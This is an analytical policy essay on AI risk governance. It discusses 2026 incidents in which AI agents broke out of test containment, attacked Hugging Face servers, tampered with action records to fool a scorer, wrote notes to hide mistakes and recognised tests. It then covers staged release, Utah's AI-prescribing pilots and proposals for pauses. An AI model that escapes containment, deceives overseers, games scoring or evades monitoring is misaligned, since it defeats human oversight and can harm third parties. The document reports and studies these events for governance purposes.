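The July incidents show that agents can break through containment and deceive people without anyone telling them to. Concluding that such failures will grow into a disaster requires further assumptions, such as that future agents will keep going after people try to stop them, and that they will want something more than a good test score. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, and METR found that when the agents tampered with their records, they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. In Carlsmith's six-step argument, the incidents are evidence for the third step, that it is hard to build capable systems that don't seek power in unintended ways. They provide very little evidence about the fifth, in which humanity permanently loses power.

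How much an incident should change someone's mind depends on how likely it would have been even if AI were fairly safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person sees a 20 percent chance that agents will one day escape human control on a large scale. Suppose also that an incident like this was 90 percent likely by now if such an escape is coming, and 50 percent likely if it is not, because immature technology often fails. The incident should then raise the person's estimate from 20 to 31 percent. If the 50 percent figure were 10 percent instead, the estimate should rise to 69 percent. The incident cannot show which of those two figures is right, so it could justify either mild concern or alarm.

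Companies face this problem when they publish risk ratings. Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 and rated Mythos 5.2 "low" in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026) reports some of the evidence. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But it was also more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

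The change of rating is a useful signal, since a company has commercial reasons not to make it. Neither rating corresponds to a number, so the change can't replace *p* in a formula for delay.

### Incidents as ordinary correction

Someone who shares Wildavsky's faith in trial and error can see the same events as encouraging, because the errors were small and people found them and are fixing them. dpa-AFX's *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026) describes one group of researchers who regard the attack mainly as a security failure that better containment and monitoring can prevent. Another group thinks that containment is not enough and that the models themselves must stop pursuing unintended goals.

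There is some evidence that correction works. OpenAI found that models sometimes wrote notes telling themselves to hide mistakes or misbehaviour as they continued a long task. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that such instructions appeared in 2.15 percent of the notes OpenAI monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, but 0.27 percent for the later GPT-6 Astra. Serious incidents also seem rare. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude found nothing as severe as four incidents the company already knew about.

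But progress has not been steady. According to OpenAI's own documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to get round restrictions and take unauthorised actions. Nobody outside the companies can calculate how often this happens. When OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, it warned that they did not show how common misbehaviour was, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst. Systematic logs would make a trend easier to see.

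Goodin objected to Wildavsky that trial and error suits only small errors that people notice and correct promptly. The attack on Hugging Face was small compared with a catastrophe, but OpenAI noticed it late, and its first correction failed. The agents were communicating again on the day engineers finished rebuilding the server.

The second attempt at correction also involved a delay. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models while it strengthened its security, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. People who trust ordinary correction and people who want to slow down can agree on a pause like this, which follows a specific failure and gives engineers time to fix it, but they disagree about whether to pause before the next failure appears.

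One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The July agents' plans were unusually easy to reconstruct because the agents showed no sign of trying to disguise their written reasoning, even though they looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. If later models hide their reasoning or reason without writing it down, people may not notice an error in time to correct it. That is a good reason not to count on learning from the next incident, but it depends on a forecast about future models that the July transcripts cannot confirm.

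## Staged release

The July incidents happened during tests with reduced safeguards, so they leave open how the same models would behave with ordinary customers. To find out, a developer has to let some customers in, and staged release limits how many people bear the risk in the meantime. A complete procedure has four parts:

1. Choose a first group that is small enough to keep a failure manageable.
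2. Decide what to measure and who will measure it.
3. Say in advance which results will allow the next stage and which will block it.
4. Keep the ability to withdraw the system or go back a stage.

The first group should also resemble later users. Experts may easily cope with faults that would harm the public, so a smooth trial with experts is weak evidence that a system is safe for everyone else. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) adds that outside auditors may keep quiet about bad results if they fear losing early access. It proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets that access.

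### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. OpenAI had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values a model learns in training. It released the version with 124 million parameters that month, and those with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that OpenAI held back the larger versions because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media.

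During those nine months OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave four research groups access to the larger versions. OpenAI reported these findings with the last release:

- People surveyed by Cornell University gave text from the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.
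- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the largest version's text. In August the company had written that a practical detector would probably need 99.9 percent accuracy or more.
- There was "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam, but no sign that they had started.

The first and last findings favoured release, and the other two were reasons for caution. OpenAI had no rule for weighing them. In August it had said only that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plan, without saying how serious either would have to be.

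Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of keeping the model from academics who could have studied it. The title of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) shows the tone of some press coverage. The lack of visible misuse doesn't settle whether the critics were right, because it could mean either that the danger was imaginary or that the delay helped. OpenAI also admitted it could not see what governments and skilled criminals were doing.

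The delay worked only as long as others cooperated. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided not to publish a copy, but students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI had finished. OpenAI kept to its schedule partly to give other developers an example of a full staged release.

### Restricted releases in 2026

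In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at exploiting software flaws. It asked those organisations to use the model to secure their own systems. In June the company publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. In October, when the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index, the model was still open only to selected users.

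The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) compares its rollout with Anthropic's handling of Mythos. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that in early August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and slowed its development. OpenAI's two-week training pause after the Hugging Face attack had also covered Astra, although the model took no part in the attack. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

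The release began two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes two kinds of staging:

- **By customer.** A limited set of organisations got access first, through OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cybersecurity. Most paying users would follow "over the coming days".
- **By task.** At launch Astra would review code and fix flaws, but refused to write working attacks. OpenAI planned to loosen this for Daybreak members within weeks.

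Staging by task probably protects people more than giving some customers access a few days early. A few days is too short for those customers to fix many flaws, whereas the refusals remain in place after the public gets access. But the refusals also hinder defenders, who often need a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate security work.

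Before the launch, OpenAI tested Astra on tasks modelled on the Hugging Face attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target in 48 percent of cases, and Astra never did. However, Astra may have recognised that the tests were simulations, as it often did in the British institute's replays. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's when testers asked both models to evade monitoring.

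OpenAI decides for itself whether a model may advance. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The company does sometimes stop a launch. At the end of September, it pulled the release of its next version, GPT-6.1, over security worries, according to Hale (2026) in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

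### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah has made its stages much more explicit. On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes acne treatments. Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) explains. Doctors check its work in three stages:

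| Patients | Check |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| Next 400 | The AI sends prescriptions itself, and physicians review all of them weekly |
| All later patients | Physicians review at least 10 percent of prescriptions each month |

To advance, the AI must agree with the physicians at least 95 percent of the time. It must also miss no "hard stops", which are cases it has to block or pass to a physician, such as a pregnant patient or severe acne. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says missing a benchmark "stops the advance". The company must report any severe injury within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. The state can end the pilot at any time.

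In April, Utah was already letting another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions. That month, Eric Bressman argued in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that companies were setting their own benchmarks and that risks should be measured by regulators before deployment, "not discovered after harm occurs". Utah's answer is that companies may propose benchmarks, but the state has to approve them. Bressman's point about measuring risks before deployment is harder to answer, because the first stages involve very few patients.

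### What a stage can detect

Suppose that each case has the same probability *h* of causing harm, and that cases are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* cases is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *h*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *h* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, so after 100 harmless cases the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. The table also shows how likely a trial is to reveal a harm that occurs in one case in 10,000.

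| Cases without harm | Highest plausible rate of harm | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 harm at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

Nolla's first two stages cover 500 patients, so with one prescription each they would miss a 1-in-10,000 harm 95 percent of the time. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose worst effects are mostly redness or peeling. For a chatbot with 100 million users, the same rate would harm 10,000 people. The 1,250 cases in the table match the number physicians check in another Utah pilot, in which Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, physicians approve the first 250 requests in advance and review the next 1,000 afterwards.

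The number of cases that test a particular risk is often smaller than the total. If only 10 of Nolla's first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop (an invented figure), the software could catch all 10 and still have a flaw that makes it miss a quarter of such patients over time. Utah originally let Doctronic's AI advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Because the AI handled nearly 200 medicines, physicians might have seen some of them once or not at all. The state has corrected this by requiring 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines.

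The agreement test is also fairly weak with only 100 cases. An AI that physicians would disagree with 8 percent of the time has about an 18 percent chance of matching their judgement in at least 95 of them. The physicians may be wrong too. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians in Doctronic's pilot agreed with the AI's renewal decisions 91 percent of the time, but that the figure rose to 97 percent after a second physician reviewed the cases.

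Detection becomes harder in the final stage. If physicians check one prescription in ten, the software would have to write 300,000 before they had reviewed 30,000. Patients will report a severe rash, but they may never learn that the software chose the wrong cream.

The formula doesn't cover injuries that take longer to appear than the trial lasts, or deliberate attacks, since attackers look for the cases where a system fails. An outside team that tried to trick Doctronic's software found possible weaknesses that ordinary patients would be unlikely to reveal, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A developer who replaces the model between stages also has to start counting again, at least for any behaviour the update could have changed.

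Testing before release can cover more cases than the early part of a live trial. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser said the company had tried its system on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. If the system had handled all of them well and they resembled real patients, they would be far stronger evidence than the first 500 patients. A live trial is still useful because real patients take blurred photographs, forget to mention a medicine or misunderstand the instructions.

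### Weights, internal use and commercial pressure

A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. If it publishes the model's weights, the file of learned parameters, anyone can keep a copy, and the company can no longer switch the model off. Weights can also leak before a company intends to publish them. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through its own service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

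Staged release also does not protect anyone from a model that the company has not yet released. OpenAI could use the largest GPT-2 model during the nine months it withheld it from the public, but this mattered little because GPT-2 only wrote text. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not yet been released to customers. To address risks before release, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for models at the critical level, regardless of its release plans. Such limits on internal use are a separate measure from staged release.

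Finally, a company loses money while customers wait. When most subscribers still had no access to Astra several days after its launch, they complained, and Altman promised to put it "in everyone's hands" as quickly as possible, according to NewsBricks' *GPT-6 Astra Delayed as Jensen Huang Declares AGI Has arrived*. There is no evidence that OpenAI dropped a safeguard in response. But outsiders could not easily tell if a company cut a stage from two weeks to one unless it had already published the stage's length and exit conditions. Nolla also has an incentive to shorten its early stage, since it charges about $5 a month for its app and two physicians must read every prescription in that stage. It cannot do so by itself, because the state has to approve the move to the next stage.

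### Whether wider use finds faults sooner

Developers who favour a quick general release argue, like Wildavsky, that people learn what is safe by using things. Under the detection formula, a wider release does reveal faults sooner. If a fault harms one user in 10,000, the first case will appear after about ten days on average in a trial with 1,000 new users a day, but after about 15 minutes in a release that reaches a million new users a day.

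But someone still has to notice the harm, trace it to the AI and fix it. If that takes a week, the small trial will harm about one more person on average, and the large release about 700. With wider use, the fault appears sooner but harms many more people before it is fixed. Under Goodin's conditions, that is acceptable only when each error is small and soon noticed.

The case for wider use is stronger in computer security, where the faults are in other people's systems. OpenAI argues that defenders should use advanced models to find weaknesses before attackers do. If a developer first gives access only to large organisations, it leaves out volunteers who maintain small but widely used programs, and attackers may use another company's model to find the flaws in those programs first. This is a reason to give more defenders early access, which a developer can do without giving everyone the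 same tools.

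## Pauses, waiting periods and bans

Staged release limits who may use a finished model, but the developer can still train the next one as fast as it likes. Most proposals for pauses, waiting periods and bans would slow development itself. The mildest makes one company wait two weeks before using a new model to help with its research, while the most severe would forbid superintelligence worldwide, with no end date.

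### The main proposals

The March 2023 letter called for a training pause of at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It argued partly from precedent, noting that societies had already restricted human cloning and inheritable changes to human genes.

Two proposals from the autumn of 2025 set no end date. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a worldwide treaty that would put every large collection of AI chips under the supervision of an international authority and make it illegal to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 unsupervised. The treaty would also outlaw research into more efficient AI, because better methods could make even a few chips dangerous. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published that October, calls for a ban on developing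 superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. It does not specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The tools would allow development to be slowed later, but the letter itself would not slow it.

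In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills that would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department has a full staff and has written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that "advanced" would mean trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the department could adjust every year. By outside estimates, GPT-4 used about twice that. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. Taken literally, this would stop a company from retraining a model already on sale to remove a dangerous fault.

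Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. Their summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any AI that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which some people would say models now on sale can do. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the later version requires an AI to exceed human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity.

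MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's office justified the bill by citing the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the companies' own statements that they would pause if their technology outran their safeguards. These are reasons for a pause, but justifying a permanent ban also requires the claim that nobody will ever learn to build superintelligence safely. Under the bill, companies that broke the law could be forced to dissolve, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

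A milder bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

The table compares these proposals with the two Dario Amodei made in the autumn of 2026 and with the steps Anthropic has taken alone.

| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | What would end it | Main grounds |
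|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The date | Possible catastrophe, earlier pauses in biology |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Work towards superintelligence | Indefinitely | Knowing how to build it safely | Argument that it would kill everyone |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Indefinitely | Scientific agreement and public support | Dangers from lost jobs to extinction |
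| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not specified | Not specified | AI automating AI research |
| Sanders–Casar pause, September 2026 | Training or changing advanced AI | Until the new department is ready | Full staff and safety rules | The 2026 incidents, companies' promises |
| Sanders–Casar ban, September 2026 | Superintelligence | Permanently | Nothing | The same |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Advances that outpace safety work | Perhaps an extra year or two | Evidence of safety at each checkpoint | AI speeding up AI research, the Hugging Face attack |
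| Amodei, November 2026 | Using a much stronger model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days for each model | The date, unless an agency extends it | The same |
| Anthropic alone, November 2026 | The same use, and training of its next model | 14 days for each model, and at least six weeks | The date, and the company's own judgement | The same |

### What Amodei would do with the time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) judges a slowdown by how developers would use the time. He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for developers to learn much from them, but describes today's models as an almost endless source of insight into how AI goes wrong.

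By this reasoning, a slowdown is most useful after models first show dangerous behaviour but before any could do catastrophic damage with it. A pause in 2023 would have come too early and only postponed that period. Bostrom's advice to build quickly and then wait is based on a similar idea.

But next year's models will teach researchers even more, so the argument needs a reason not to wait another year. Amodei's reason is that he worries a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is his judgement, and the July attack was far smaller, reaching dozens of servers.

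His other reason is that AI now speeds up AI development. METR, an outside group, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four uses that Amodei has for the time:

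- **Operations:** better monitoring, sandboxes, data management and training environments.
- **Alignment:** keeping models safe as they become more capable.
- **Interpretability:** finding out what happens inside a model and why it behaves unexpectedly.
- **Testing:** broader evaluations and independent audits, since powerful models may evade the present ones.

A company can speed up the operational work by moving staff to it. Interpretability research more clearly needs time, because current methods are limited and nobody knows how to produce discoveries on demand.

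The September plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. That step matters for the other two because outsiders need access to confirm a slowdown.

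### Fourteen days, six weeks and 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law based on the plan. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block it, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Models that reached certain capabilities could not advance without matching improvements in safety. The law would also include a waiting period.

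Amodei proposes a waiting period in response to recursive self-improvement, which he treats as a spectrum. At one end, AI writes code for filtering data, as it has for years. At the other, a model builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. He would limit self-improvement by forbidding companies, for 60 to 90 days, to use a much more capable model to improve later models, and an agency could lengthen that period substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

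Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work. It also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to at least January. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh (2026) adds in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

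The waiting period slows research less than its length suggests, because the company can go on using older models. Suppose research goes *r* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of *W* days, the company does work that the new model would have helped it finish in *W*/*r* days, so it loses

*W* × (1 − 1/*r*)

days.

| Speed with the new model | Loss from a 14-day wait | Loss from a 90-day wait |
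|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 81 days |

This is a sensible feature of the design. The wait has little downside while AI helps only a little, and the downside grows as self-improvement becomes more powerful. The wait also limits how quickly generations of AI can follow one another, even if training takes no time. A 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait about 26.

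The law would have to define "much more capable" carefully. If it compared each model with the one just before it, a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait would prevent this.

### Too weak, or too good for Anthropic

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks both waits are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI escapes control after six more generations and that all progress stops during each wait. A 14-day wait for each generation would then postpone the disaster by 84 days. Since research would continue with older models, the delay would be shorter, at 42 days if each model doubled the speed of research. But the calculation leaves out the main purpose of the wait, which is to let people study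 a model before it helps build the next. Two weeks may be enough to find an obvious fault, but it is very little time for interpretability research. The UK institute's investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour came out months after the attack.

Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI also considers the plan too fast. He said nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time, because neither scientists nor regulators know how to tell reliably whether a model will be dangerous. Companies might then carry on as before with official approval. The same objection applies to any rule that stops restricting a model once it passes a test, including Marcus's safety cases.

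Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that the first reason applies only if rivals keep building AI. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone joined it. If the answer is no, the disagreement is about whether companies can make AI safe while building it, which Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts without explaining.

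Other critics think the plan serves Anthropic too well. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that incumbents with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also said that Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. That second complaint is fair, since the plan gives an agency a lot of discretion. The first is weaker, because the rules would apply to a start-up only if it came close to the frontier.

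This is the usual meaning of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. Westover and Sheffield use the same term for their own worry, although they want much stricter rules and Le Pogam wants fewer.

Anthropic does have a commercial interest. It raised a record $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei published the outline. A legal wait for every company would remove the disadvantage of waiting alone and could help the leading company stay ahead. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to Amodei's essay. The rise still suggests that investors did not see a six-week wait as a serious loss.

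Tech Trenches also found that Anthropic had listed a delay of "more than a month" as a business risk in its October prospectus. This earlier mention makes the delay more likely to be real, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties. But nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume.

The laws the company supports are a better test of its sincerity. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI praised the essay, but said the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an October draft that contained little of what Amodei now proposes. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because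 the ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. That explanation was plausible in October, but it will be less so if Anthropic does not support a stronger bill now that Amodei has outlined one.

### Rival companies and antitrust law

A company that slows down alone may only change who is ahead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to postpone its next training run. When several companies are within a few months of each other, more capable AI arrives almost on schedule even if one of them stops.

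Häggström answers that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay, whatever its rivals do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Its supporters hope that a stop would alarm other people into acting, so the time gained matters less. Amodei relies on example in a different way. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. This could well spread fairly undemanding practices, such as admitting outside evaluators, but it seems less likely to persuade a rival to give up its lead.

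Companies could also agree to stop together. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. Such a promise doesn't require the developer to do anything as long as one rival refuses. Tech Trenches made this complaint about an earlier pledge by Anthropic.

A joint pause could also violate US antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Lawfare argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages companies from cooperating on safety. The law has a good purpose here, because companies that agreed to postpone new models might also keep prices high and avoid the expense of competing.

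*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways for developers to stop when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with one another to pause, or hire a common auditor and all pause if any model fails. A law could also require them to run the tests and pause. Antitrust is a serious objection to a private agreement, but a legal duty largely avoids it because each company would be obeying the government, not making a deal with its rivals. Amodei suggests limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation without such a law. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Anthropic has also asked regulators for guidance on what is permissible.

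### China

A US law does not bind Chinese companies. Amodei shares some of Treasury Secretary Bessent's concern, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can protect that lead by tightening export controls on chips. Anthropic has likewise argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it.

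In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how long such a lead would last. Gan models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through knowledge that reaches it from the leader. At first, the leader's knowledge accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

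This supports the view that the leader can pause briefly by itself, but not for long. Gan also finds that if the follower keeps racing, a milder rule, a waiting period much like Amodei's, lowers the risk that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the risk for the world as a whole. The waiting period slows the leader most at a late stage, when the follower can catch up and have very capable systems of its own. In the model, the follower's safety research is only half as productive as the leader's, which probably contributes to the increase in overall risk.

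Reducing diffusion gives the leader more time. Anthropic used its six-week delay partly to protect its next model's weights from theft, and if Gan is right about diffusion, that protection could matter more than the delay itself.

### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, and both can continue safety research. But each could gain by secretly resuming development, so each has to monitor the other. An agreement is possible only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

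How much monitoring the two countries need depends on the response window, the time one has to act after the other starts to cheat. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After two years, each country would have 16 times as much computing power and could do research four times as fast. A follower that cheated would then reach the leader's frozen level in 5.74 months, down from 12 months at the start of the pause. This would make compliance harder to sustain even if neither side had broken the agreement.

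In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive once the window is shorter than 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Other assumptions give other dates:

| Assumption | How long both countries have reason to comply |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

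Under the main assumptions, the two governments would have to review the terms well before month 19, perhaps after a year, to leave time for negotiation. No single change in the table would sustain the five-year pause in Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China stop from 2035 to 2040. A pause would be harder to sustain between more equal rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

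The decimals make these dates look more certain than they are. Gan calls the calibration illustrative and takes several inputs from the AI Futures Project's guesses, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down. He assumes what each government would gain from cooperating. He also assumes the leader's response window stays at 12 months. If it shrinks too, the agreement could fail sooner. The cost of monitoring covers only resources, although a government may be more worried about letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. Even when an agreement would benefit both countries, they may race because each expects the other to.

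The general result is more convincing than the dates because it follows from the growth of computing power. The window would shrink much more slowly if the agreement limited the number of chips as well as their use. That limit would be expensive, since companies use the same chips to serve their customers, but inspectors would already be counting the chips under Plan A.

Computing power that builds up during a pause could also cause a sudden jump when the pause ends. At Gan's rates, developers would have about 1,000 times as much computing power after a five-year pause and could do research 32 times as fast. They might then pass through several dangerous stages before anyone could react.

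The best reply is that safety knowledge builds up too. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64 percent, and two years cut it by 87 percent. These figures are assumptions, because Gan chose the rate of safety research so that a one-year pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The model may also understate the danger of a jump, because it makes the danger of each advance depend on its size and on what people know about safety, and speed matters only because it leaves less time to learn more. Governments could reduce that danger by limiting the speed of advances when the pause ends. A short waiting period hardly raises the problem, because training continues throughout.

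### Temporary rules that become permanent

Opponents of a pause also fear that it would never end. Two precedents give this fear some support. The recombinant DNA guidelines went unchanged for years, and Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium led to permanent closures. The risk of a pause becoming permanent differs greatly between the AI proposals.

The risk that a delay never ends is smallest for Anthropic's own steps, because a company with shareholders and impatient customers is much more likely to end a delay too soon than to prolong it forever. Amodei's legal waiting period is 90 days, but he would let an agency extend it substantially and names no maximum. A cautious agency could extend it to several years, because officials would be blamed for a disaster but not for benefits that arrived late, as the FDA's critics said about new medicines. Congress could guard against this by making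 every extension expire unless the agency publishes new reasons for it.

The Sanders–Casar pause ends when the new department has a full staff and safety rules, and AI companies can't bring that about. A president who opposed the pause could end it too early by quickly filling the department with people who would write minimal rules. Senators who supported it could make it last too long by delaying the appointments for years. Setting a date by which Congress had to vote again would be safer.

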